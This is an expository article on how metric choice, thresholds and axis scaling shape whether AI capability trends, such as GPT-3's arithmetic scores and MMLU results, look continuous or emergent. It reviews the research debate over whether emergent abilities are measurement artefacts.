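# How the choice of metric decides whether an AI trend looks continuous

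## What it means for a trend to look continuous

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence by comparing a series of systems on a metric such as test score, error rate or the length of the tasks a system can finish. They plot the results against time, the size of the systems or the computing power used to train them. Forecasters care about the shape of the curve because a steady trend is easier to extrapolate than one with sudden jumps. But the shape depends partly on the metric, and the same systems can improve gradually by one measure and abruptly by another.

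GPT-3, the language model OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), is a clear example. It predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. OpenAI trained eight versions on 300 billion tokens each. They ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model.

One plot of these models shows pretraining loss: the average surprise of a model at the next token of text held out from its training. Surprise here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For n tokens,

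loss = −(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + … + log p(token n)],

where each probability takes the preceding tokens into account. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Cross-entropy and log-perplexity are other names for the same quantity. As training computation grows, the loss of the GPT-3 models falls smoothly, with only small deviations from a power law.

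A power law has the form y = a·x^b. Taking logarithms gives log y = log a + b·log x, so the points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported such lines for loss over more than six orders of magnitude, and the GPT-3 models extended the trend by another two orders.

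The other plot shows benchmark accuracy, the share of a fixed set of questions that a model gets right. The questions were 2,000 random three-digit additions, scored by exact match, which gives 1 for a wholly correct answer and 0 for anything else. The six smallest models all scored below 1%, the model with 13 billion parameters scored 8.4%, and the largest scored 80.4%.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) treats this contrast as typical of large models and compares it to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days. The comparison shows that the two plots differ in subject as well as in metric. Loss averages over text of every kind, and three-digit sums are a tiny part of that text. Some of the contrast may therefore come from the narrower subject and some from the scoring rule. Researchers still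 dispute how much of such "emergence" the scoring rule accounts for.

### Three claims in one word

Neither plot could show a discontinuity in the mathematical sense, because that depends on how a function behaves arbitrarily close to a point, and the eight models are too far apart to show this. Both a smooth curve and a broken one can pass through any eight such points. Training more models would narrow the gaps but never close them, since a model has a whole number of parameters. The scores on the vertical axis also change in steps, since a test of 2,000 questions cannot register a change smaller than 0.05 percentage points. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) gives this limited resolution as one reason why small models can seem to lack an ability altogether.

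People who call an AI trend continuous must therefore mean something else, and usually they mean a mixture of three things:

- No step is large compared with the progress before it. A step that is large in this way is a jump.
- The slope does not change. Where the slope changes abruptly while the value does not, the curve has a kink.
- The early points predict the later ones.

A trend can have some of these properties without the others. A bank balance that doubles every year has a constantly changing slope, and each year's gain exceeds all the earlier gains combined, yet a few statements are enough to predict it. A road that turns from a gentle gradient to a steep one has no step anywhere, but nobody could infer the steep part from the gentle part. The minute hand of a station clock moves only in jumps, but they are predictable because they happen on schedule.

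The literature has often conflated abruptness with unpredictability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they inferred that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. That inference assumes that an ability that appears abruptly could not have been predicted. Schaeffer and colleagues list the two properties separately, as sharpness and unpredictability, which seems better.

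Predictability in particular needs its own evidence for each quantity. Loss has a good record. Scores on particular tasks have a worse one: *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and adds that a careful choice of metric reduces the irregularity without removing it. (Why some descriptions of the past support predictions and others do not is the subject of a riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman.)

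### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

To compare step sizes or slopes is to compare differences between numbers, which assumes that those differences are meaningful. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing information.

Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. Second place beats third, but the gap could be a tenth of a second or ten minutes, and any renumbering that keeps the order would work as well. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. Its zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, and the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A value y on an interval scale can be replaced only by ay + b, with a positive. Length is a ratio scale. It has a true zero, so a plank that is twice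 as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres, and the only permissible change is multiplication by a positive constant.

Accuracy on an addition benchmark is a ratio scale when it is used to count correct sums, so 80% is twice 40%. When it is used to measure how good a model is at addition, it is hard to defend as more than ordinal, because the test does not establish that going from 10% to 20% is the same improvement as going from 80% to 90%. Loss is ambiguous in the same way. The claim that progress is accelerating needs at least an interval scale, so it can be true of the score but have no clear meaning for the ability.

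### What rescaling preserves

If a measure is only ordinal, anyone may replace the plotted quantity y with g(y), where g is an increasing function. Such rescalings are routine. Perplexity, for example, is the exponential of loss. If g is smooth and its slope is positive everywhere, three features of the original curve f(x) carry over to the new curve g(f(x)).

Applying g preserves the order of the models, since a higher value of y always gives a higher value of g(y). It also preserves a true jump, meaning a break in the underlying curve and not just a big step between two measured points. If the curve approaches different values from the left and the right, g maps them to different values. Applying g to a curve with no break cannot introduce one.

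A kink in the old curve also appears in the new one, with the same ratio between the slopes on its two sides. By the chain rule, the slope of the new curve at any point is g′(f(x)) times the old slope. The curve has a single value at a kink, so g′ is the same on both sides and cancels out of the ratio. Suppose loss falls by 0.02 a month until it reaches 2.0 and by 0.03 a month after that. Perplexity at that moment is e², about 7.39, and its rate of fall goes from about 0.148 a month to about 0.222. The rate increases by a factor of 1.5 on both scales.

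### What rescaling destroys

Straightness and curvature do not survive. Differentiating a second time gives

(g∘f)″ = g″(f)·(f′)² + g′(f)·f″,

so a straight line, for which f″ is zero, acquires a bend whenever g itself is curved. The converse is more unsettling: any smooth curve that always rises becomes a straight line if one takes g to be the inverse of f. (The trick fails for a curve with a kink, because the inverse then has a kink too and is not a smooth rescaling.) Growth rates go the same way, since the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line.

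Even the straight lines for loss depend on such a choice. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, write the power law with an irreducible floor, a level of loss that no amount of computation would remove:

loss − floor = α·C^β,

where C is training computation. The points form a straight line on logarithmic axes only after one subtracts the floor. In one set of their runs β is −0.091, which means that ten times the computation removes about 19% of the remaining excess. On ordinary axes this is a curve that flattens out, and it looks like diminishing returns. Raise the excess loss to the power of −11 and the result is almost exactly proportional to computation.

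The size of a step relative to earlier steps also depends on the scale. The table gives the addition scores from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and shows each step first as a difference and then as a ratio, which is what a logarithmic axis displays.

| Parameters | Sums right | Change in percentage points | Ratio to the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% | – | – |
| 350 million | 0.45% | +0.30 | 3.0 |
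| 760 million | 0.30% | −0.15 | 0.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55% | +0.25 | 1.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75% | +0.20 | 1.4 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | +0.15 | 1.2 |
| 13 billion | 8.40% | +7.50 | 9.3 |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | +72.0 | 9.6 |

The last step is far larger than any earlier one in percentage points, but about equal to the previous step as a ratio. Schaeffer and colleagues measure this difference with an "emergence score", which divides the whole rise from lowest to highest value by the size of a typical step (the square root of the median squared step). Seven equal steps would score 7. The same test results score 321 as raw percentages and about 10 as logarithms. The logarithmic figure deserves some caution because logarithms magnify noise among the small models, where the dip from 0.45% to 0.30% amounts to three sums out of 2,000.

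Changing the scale can change the ratio between average slopes over long segments, even though it leaves the ratio between the slopes at a kink unchanged. Take a quantity that doubles every year for eight years, from 1 to 256. It gains 15 in the first four years and 240 in the last four, so a line through each half would suggest that progress became sixteen times as fast, although nothing happened in year four. On a logarithmic scale, the two halves have the same slope. The factor g′ cancels only when both slopes belong to the same point, and a long segment passes through many values, each with its own factor. Real data consist of separate points, so estimating a kink requires averaging over some stretch on each side, and the longer the stretches, the more the estimate depends on the scale.

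### Thresholds

A threshold assigns 0 to every value below some level and 1 to every value above it, so distinct values are merged and cannot be recovered. Rescaling also changes the vertical axis, but it can be reversed. For example, taking the logarithm of perplexity gives back the loss.

A threshold can also create a true jump, which no smooth rescaling can do. If five models assign probabilities of 0.45, 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53 to the correct one of two options, a rule that gives credit when that option has the higher probability scores them 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Exact match works the same way on a single answer, but its average over thousands of questions may still rise gradually if different questions cross the threshold at different model sizes.

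Not every abrupt rise under such a rule is an artefact. Wei and colleagues plotted loss beside the error rate for three text-generation tasks on which LaMDA, a family of Google models, had shown sudden gains. The loss was already improving while the error rate stayed near 100%, so there was real progress that the scoring rule had hidden. But the loss also had an "elbow", which the scoring rule cannot have caused, at the point where the error rate began to fall.

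*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tests for threshold effects by replacing exact match with a continuous score. Exact match requires every token to be right, so the continuous score is the loss on the worst token in the answer. Models learning addition still clustered around two values on this score, so thresholding alone could not explain the split.

### The horizontal axis

The choice of horizontal axis, like that of the vertical axis, affects whether a trend looks continuous, and it accounts for much of the shape of the GPT-3 addition scores. On a logarithmic axis of model size, the scores form what Ganguli and colleagues call a "hockey stick". On a linear axis, the seven smaller models crowd into the left-hand 8% of the plot. The average gain is about 0.6 percentage points per billion parameters up to the 13-billion model and about 0.4 from there to the largest, so the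 long final stretch is, if anything, shallower. No model in the series has between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the path across that gap is unknown on either axis.

Replacing size with its logarithm is also a smooth rescaling, with the same guarantees for order, true jumps and kinks. Switching to a different quantity has no such guarantees, because it can change the order of the models. Wei and colleagues point out that Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher but used a similar amount of training computation. The two are therefore close together on an axis of computation and far apart on an axis of size. The horizontal axis can also be loss or date, though the eight GPT-3 models would form a single vertical column if plotted against publication date.

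## Arithmetic in GPT-3, scored by whole answers and by digits

In 2022, two groups reported that scores on many other tasks had jumped as GPT-3's addition scores had. One group had built the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark (BIG-Bench), a shared collection of tests that its contributors thought too hard for the language models of the day. According to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), it has 204 tasks, written by 450 authors from 132 institutions, on subjects from linguistics to software development. The best models averaged less than 20 on a scale where human experts would score close to 100.

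The BIG-Bench paper rated each task for "linearity" (steady improvement with model size) and "breakthroughness" (a sudden rise at some size). *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) lists identifying chemical elements and detecting figures of speech among the tasks with high breakthroughness.

The other group was Wei and colleagues, who took four of their eight main examples from BIG-Bench. They traced the idea of emergence to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", and borrowed a general definition in which a system shows emergence when a change in amount makes it behave in a new way. For language models given a few worked examples and then a question, they counted an ability as emergent if models scored near chance up to some size and well above chance beyond it. On a mixed arithmetic test, GPT-3 began to score above chance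 at 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) said that the model size at which an ability appears can change. A 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM scored above chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA had not, perhaps because of better training data. Arithmetic was also not a typical case. When two of the paper's authors sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand, they found that mathematical tasks were emergent less often than most. The paper was still influential, with more than 5,500 citations by the count in *Emergence* (2025).

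### What the first reports said about scoring

The BIG-Bench paper reported that abrupt rises in accuracy could disappear under scores that gave partial credit, and that loss on the same task could improve smoothly. Wei and colleagues warned that exact match on long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence".

They compared loss with error rate on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks: the three text-generation tasks on which LaMDA had shown hidden progress, and three classification tasks. On all six, the loss fell while the score stayed flat.

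In a second test, however, the jump remained under every metric. They replotted the results for three tasks that require a written answer, using all the metrics that BIG-Bench supplied. These included BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlap with a reference text, and BLEURT, a trained scoring model. Jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right, so the authors called the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation".

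The replotting is weaker evidence than it looks. Schaeffer and colleagues later showed by simulation that BLEU and one version of ROUGE are sharp metrics, which drop steeply when the error rate per token rises from 5% to 10%. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the match rates for sequences of one to four words, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no four-word sequence. They did not simulate BLEURT, so the jump under that metric needs another explanation.

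### From digits to whole answers

Schaeffer and colleagues turned the suspicion about metrics into a formula. Suppose that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss = (N/c)^α, with c positive and α negative.

Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives the probability p of the correct token:

p = exp(−loss) = exp(−(N/c)^α).

An answer of L tokens passes exact match only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

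accuracy ≈ p^L = exp(−L·(N/c)^α).

The alternative metric is token edit distance, the number of tokens that one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. If the model writes the right number of tokens, the expected distance is

edit distance ≈ L(1 − p).

For a five-digit answer with one token per digit, the formulas give:

| Probability per digit (p) | Loss per digit | Whole answers right | Expected wrong digits |
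|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one wrong digit, as does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9, but the first increase adds 14 percentage points of accuracy and the second adds 42.

Under the power law, L only multiplies the loss, so five-digit answers reach a given accuracy when the loss per digit is a fifth of the level at which single digits reached it. Getting there always takes the same multiple of N (25 times, if α is −0.5). On a logarithmic axis of model size, the five-digit curve is therefore the single-digit curve moved to the right, with the same steepness. The count of wrong digits is the single-digit curve turned upside down and multiplied by five. If the formula holds, whole-answer accuracy shows a jump and the count of wrong digits does not mainly because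 the tested models are near the bottom of the five-digit curve and higher up the single-digit one.

The digits of an answer are not independent, since a missed carry in one column can make the next one wrong. The paper acknowledges this, and describes one step of its appendix as "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry". Assuming independence matters less for accuracy than for edit distance. The probability of a whole answer is exactly the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given that the earlier ones are right, so the accuracy formula needs those probabilities to be similar but does not need independence. The edit distance formula does need it, because edit distance depends on what the model writes after a mistake.

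Variation between questions is a bigger problem. If a model has p = 1 on half the sums and p = 0.5 on the rest, its average p is 0.75. The formula then predicts 24% accuracy, but the model would score 52%.

### Rescoring GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the four GPT-3 models then available from OpenAI, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, after seeing two worked examples. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, improvement was gradual. As answers got longer, accuracy fell roughly geometrically and edit distance rose roughly in proportion to length, as the formulas predict.

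Berti and colleagues dispute this description of the curves, which they redrew and found to be irregular on both tasks. They also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. Conversely, a model that answers 9999 when the sum is 10000 is off by only one but matches none of the digits. Four models are also very few for judging smoothness, particularly when the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next. They did not include the 13-billion-parameter model, where GPT-3's three-digit addition first rose above near-zero accuracy.

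The formula also predicts that small models have some accuracy, but too little for an ordinary test to detect. With p = 0.3, a model gets a five-digit answer right 0.24% of the time, so it would score zero on a test of 100 sums about 78% of the time. The same 100 answers contain 500 digits, of which about 150 would be right, so scoring by digits would easily detect the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions and found that all four models did better than chance on both tasks.

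They plotted this result with accuracy on a logarithmic axis, and Berti and colleagues object that such an axis hides a rise from under 10% to nearly 100%. The objection is fair when applied to the word "smooth", because a rise can be steady in ratios and still be enormous in percentage points. But it does not affect the main finding of the larger test, that the small models' true accuracy was above zero even though they had scored zero.

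### BIG-Bench again, and jumps made to order

In their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues examined which metrics produce jumps by computing the emergence score, the total rise divided by a typical step, for the published BIG-Bench results. At most five of the tasks' 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence on any task. Jason Wei had separately compiled a list of 137 emergent abilities, and its BIG-Bench entries involved only four metrics. More than 92% of those entries used either exact match or multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise.

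This concentration fits the theory, but it would be more informative if compared with the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use the same two metrics. The count of five also depends on a cutoff, because a case had to score above 100 to qualify, as Berti and colleagues point out. Results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models would score only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. On the other hand, BIG-Bench has tens of thousands of combinations of task, metric and model family, and some of their curves will look abrupt by chance.

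The paper then rescored, by Brier score, tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped under multiple-choice grade. For a question with two outcomes, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the correct one, so lower is better. The jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues count three tasks in this demonstration, which is a small base for a general claim, and other researchers have since found jumps that remain under the Brier score.

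For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, and found that the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the score rose sharply. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed the same effect when a set of images counted as correct only if every image in it was classified correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create the appearance of emergence on its own, but not how often that happened in the language models.

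In their May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that metric choice was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the conference version later that year, they more cautiously called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and said that language models might still have real ones.

### Whole answers and advance forecasts

Jason Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often want the whole answer, as when someone asks for 15 + 23 and wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but he argued that partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would show little about a model's ability to add. He added that researchers optimise for whatever their benchmarks reward, so a benchmark should measure the behaviour that matters.

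This is a good reason to keep exact match, but it does not rebut the explanation, because exact match can be the right measure of usefulness and still be the reason the curve jumps. A user who needs correct sums will experience the jump whatever its cause.

Wei's other argument seems stronger. He wrote that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it let researchers predict the abrupt one, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. His team's loss curves showed that small models were improving even when their accuracy was not, but they didn't show when accuracy would rise sharply. The table above has the same limitation. It converts p into accuracy, so it can forecast a new model's accuracy only if someone can predict p before the model is trained.

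### Counting rare successes

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) attempted such a forecast while keeping the original pass-or-fail rule. They agreed with Schaeffer and colleagues that tests were too coarse, but thought that changing the metric did not explain the sudden rise in the original one. Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer the same question repeatedly, with some randomness, until a fixed number r of its answers pass. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r at 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts, so they could detect success rates of around one in 100,000.

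The method does not suit multiple-choice questions, because guesses are right a quarter of the time, which hides small improvements. It also overestimates the success rate on average when r is 1. If the true rate is 1%, the average value of 1/K is about 4.7%.

The authors trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They used the models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the results of the largest, assuming, as in the exact-match formula above, that the negative logarithm of the success rate follows a power law in model size. The tests were HumanEval, a set of programming problems; Date Understanding, which tests reasoning about dates; and Emoji Movie, which asks for the film that a string of emoji represents. The predictions below come from fitting a separate curve to each question, partly using the loss on the correct answers.

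| Test | Training data | Predicted success rate | Actual | Error relative to actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.987% | 5.990% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval | Code and text | 4.402% | 4.279% | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding | Code and text | 0.352% | 0.346% | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | Code and text | 0.311% | 0.261% | +19% |

The paper's headline figure, a 0.05% error, is the lowest of the four. The highest is for Emoji Movie, the test researchers had usually cited as emergent. With a single curve for each whole test, the errors ranged from about 9% to 21%.

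This is real but modest progress on Wei's challenge. The largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest, and no success rate exceeded 6%. The forecasts therefore covered the long stretch of low success rates before a jump, and they don't show whether the method could have predicted the steep part.

Hu and colleagues also found cases that their formula could not fit. On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples, success rose faster than the power law allows, which they call "accelerated emergence". They proved that a chain of steps that each follow the law cannot produce this, because the easy steps drive early progress and the hardest one then slows improvement relative to the law. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, with a faster-improving one taking over as models grow. This fitted their curves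 better, but they describe their check of the idea as superficial.

### Greedy decoding and the steepness of the rise

The derivation assumes that a model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Models often use greedy decoding instead, which always takes the most probable token. The probability of the correct token is then not enough to tell whether the model gets it right. A correct token with a probability of 0.28 may be the top choice, or two wrong tokens may rank above it.

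In *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded how often the correct next token was among a model's k most probable ones, for 24 models from four families. The negative logarithm of this rate followed a power law in model size about as closely as loss does. The power law held for k up to about 100 and failed when k approached the size of the whole vocabulary. With k = 1, the rate is the success rate of greedy decoding on a single token. Raising it to the power of the answer's length in tokens gives an S-shaped curve for whole answers, so the explanation extends to greedy decoding, though it still assumes that success on each token is independent of success on the others.

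Yue and colleagues also write that longer answers sharpen the transition. Their formula does not imply this on a logarithmic axis of model size because, as shown above, extra length moves the curve to the right without making it steeper. The exponent sets the steepness, and for k = 1 they found exponents below 0.1 on ordinary text.

That exponent is far too small to explain GPT-3's addition. Between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, accuracy on three-digit sums rose from 0.9% to 80.4%, so its negative logarithm shrank by a factor of about 22. With an exponent of 0.1, a drop that large would take more than ten trillion times as many parameters, whatever the length of the answer. GPT-3 needed 26 times as many, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.94. By this estimate, exact-match scoring explains why the rise came at such large model sizes, but the rise was steep because addition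 itself improved with size much faster than the prediction of ordinary text.

Even this steeper power law does not fit all eight models. When extended to smaller models, it predicts almost no correct answers from the 2.7-billion-parameter model, which got 15 of 2,000 sums right. Scores this low make it impossible to tell whether those were lucky guesses or whether addition improved slowly at first and then sped up, as in the accelerated cases of Hu and colleagues.

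### Verdicts in 2026

Reviews from 2026 agree that the choice of metric can create apparent jumps, but differ on how much that explains. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stays closest to the mirage argument. It presents the suddenness as contested, and contrasts the jumps in accuracy with loss and token probabilities that follow a smooth power law. That contrast is too simple, because Wei and colleagues found a bend in the loss on individual tasks. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the metric is the first thing to check, and a claim of emergence is stronger if it also holds up under a change of prompt, a different selection of test data and an examination of the mechanism.

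Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, judge that the choice of metric explains some cases but not others. The evidence from arithmetic supports that view. Berti and colleagues, in a 2026 revision of their survey, go further and argue that no benchmark curve, smooth or abrupt, can settle whether an ability is emergent. They propose looking inside the network for a compact mechanism that produces the behaviour, then checking that interfering with it changes what the model does. Researchers have done this for a few abilities, but not for most of the 137 on Wei's list.

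## Multiple-choice exams, plotted against model size and against loss

Answer length cannot explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, where a model only has to pick one of a few listed options. The best-known is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects, including law, US history and computer science.

Evaluators usually give the model a question and read off the probability it assigns to each option as the next piece of text, rather than having it write an answer. In one format, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". In another, called cloze format, the evaluator compares the probabilities of the answers' full wording, usually adjusted for length. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's choice, which scores 1 if correct and 0 otherwise.

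### Averaging over questions

Suppose that each question has a pass mark t, the amount of training computation above which models answer it correctly. Accuracy at computation C is then the share of questions whose pass mark is at or below C:

accuracy(C) = (number of questions with t ≤ C) / (number of questions).

The slope of this curve depends on how many pass marks lie near C. If 100 questions have pass marks spread evenly on a logarithmic axis from 10^20 to 10^24 operations, accuracy rises by 25 points with every tenfold increase in computation. If all 100 pass marks lie between 10^22 and 2 × 10^22, accuracy goes from zero to 100% within one doubling. Every single question jumps in both cases. (Guessing lifts the starting point to about 25% but does not affect the argument.)

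The choice of questions therefore partly determines how steep the curve is. A gradual curve is not evidence that models learn individual answers gradually, and a steep one may only mean that the questions are about equally hard.

Averaging over whole tests has a similar effect. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found that average error over many tasks could be predicted from loss, but left predicting single tasks to future work. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined its 46 tasks individually. Only 18 (the 39% quoted earlier) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores jumped, got worse, changed direction, or were too noisy to show a trend.

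### From the probability of the right answer to the mark

Real models do not always keep a question once they have passed it. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the reason in the way evaluators calculate the mark. They used twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and five families of open models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360), with between 70 million and 13 billion parameters. For many of the models they also used checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The calculation runs through four quantities:

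1. the log probability of the right answer, among everything the model could have written next
2. the probability itself, which is the exponential of that number
3. the right answer's share of the total probability of the listed options
4. accuracy, the final mark of 1 or 0.

For each question, the researchers measured how closely each quantity followed training computation within a model family. One measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 if the score always rises with computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when scored by log probability. Converting to probability made no difference, since an exponential preserves order. Dividing by the total probability of the listed options, which gives each option's share, cut the figure to about 40%, and converting to accuracy cut it further. The Brier score,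 which is calculated from these shares, did about as well as they did. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

The exponential is only a rescaling, but the division brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. Take the question of which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis, with invented probabilities for two models:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide (right) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
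| Oxygen | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Nitrogen | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Hydrogen | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Log probability of the right answer | −2.30 | −1.61 |
| Right answer's share of the four | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Brier score, summed over the options (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Mark | 1 | 0 |

The remaining probability goes to text that is not among the options. The larger model is twice as likely to produce the right answer, but its choice changes from right to wrong because the probability of "oxygen" has more than quadrupled. This could happen if a model learns which gases have to do with plants before it learns which one they absorb. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options typically rise together as computation increases. But among cases where the right answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong options varied by orders of magnitude.

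Such fluctuations need not cancel out over thousands of questions, because the mark depends on whether any single wrong option beats the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on every question of a four-option test. It scores 100% if the other 0.6 is always spread evenly over the wrong options, and 0% if it always falls on one of them. An accurate forecast of the score therefore needs information about the wrong options on each question.

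Some of the drop at the last step is built into the statistic. Even if every model above a certain size passes a question and every model below it fails, the Spearman correlation between the mark and computation cannot exceed about 0.87, because the mark has only two values. If only the top tenth of the models pass, the correlation is about 0.52. The fall from 90% to 40% is more informative, since both quantities are continuous. It also limits what we can conclude from the mirage argument of 2023, because a continuous metric may remove a jump without making the score much easier to predict.

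### Loss on the horizontal axis

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size, because a small model trained on a lot of text can match a larger one trained on less. They trained three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. They also did 28 shorter training runs with models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters. All the models used the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same architecture and the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).

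Plotted against loss, the scores of models of all sizes fell on the same curve. Plotted against computation, on most tasks they did not.

On eight of the twelve test sets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. These four were MMLU, a similarly broad Chinese exam called C-Eval, the school maths problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The 28 shorter runs all ended close to chance on them. Du and colleagues therefore proposed a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

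They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct choice also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, began to improve earlier, but they argue that this early improvement involved no knowledge of the answers. A model that always puts all its probability on A scores 0 on the quarter of questions where A is right and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 0.25 scores half that, 0.75, although its answers don't depend on the question either. The tested models beat 0.75 only once their loss was below the threshold.

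Du and colleagues use the same argument against the 2023 demonstration that jumps disappear under the Brier score. They calculate that only the largest LaMDA model tested did better than uniform guessing. Their calculation assumes that the published scores had been divided by the number of options. The objection is still serious, because a smooth improvement towards the guessing level is not an improvement at the task.

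### Whether the threshold belongs to the models

Plotting scores against loss instead of computation probably did not create the bend. In a series of models trained the same way, loss falls smoothly as computation grows, so the switch only rescales the axis smoothly, which can neither add nor remove a kink. Right-or-wrong marking did not create the bend either, since it remains when models are scored by the probability they assign to the correct choice. This is good evidence of a real change in how the models handle these exams, though it does not show that the change was abrupt.

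Du and colleagues propose a formula in which performance stays exactly at the guessing level until loss falls below a threshold. But the standard error of a score near 25% is about 0.4 percentage points on MMLU and 1.2 on the 1,346 questions of C-Eval, so small gains before the threshold would be hard to detect. Once loss falls below the threshold, scores climb gradually. The curve therefore has at most a kink, which might be the lower bend of a smooth S-shaped curve.

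For GSM8K, which requires a written answer, they used only exact match, and later work suggests that models improve even along the flat part of its curve. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a worked solution with each problem. Without hints, the models in one series scored near zero on GSM8K until training computation reached 10^22 operations. With a random half of the solution's words visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 operations upwards scored above 7%. Finishing a half-solved problem is easier, but the result shows that models with the same score of zero can differ in how much help they need.

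The question format may also matter. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested models with up to a billion parameters in cloze format and found MMLU scores above the trivial level, while larger models in the shorter runs of Du and colleagues were still close to chance. The two teams used different training text, so this is not a clean comparison. Format cannot be the whole explanation, because scores on RACE, a reading test that Du and colleagues presented in much the same way as MMLU, rose from the start. Du and colleagues think this is because RACE is easier.

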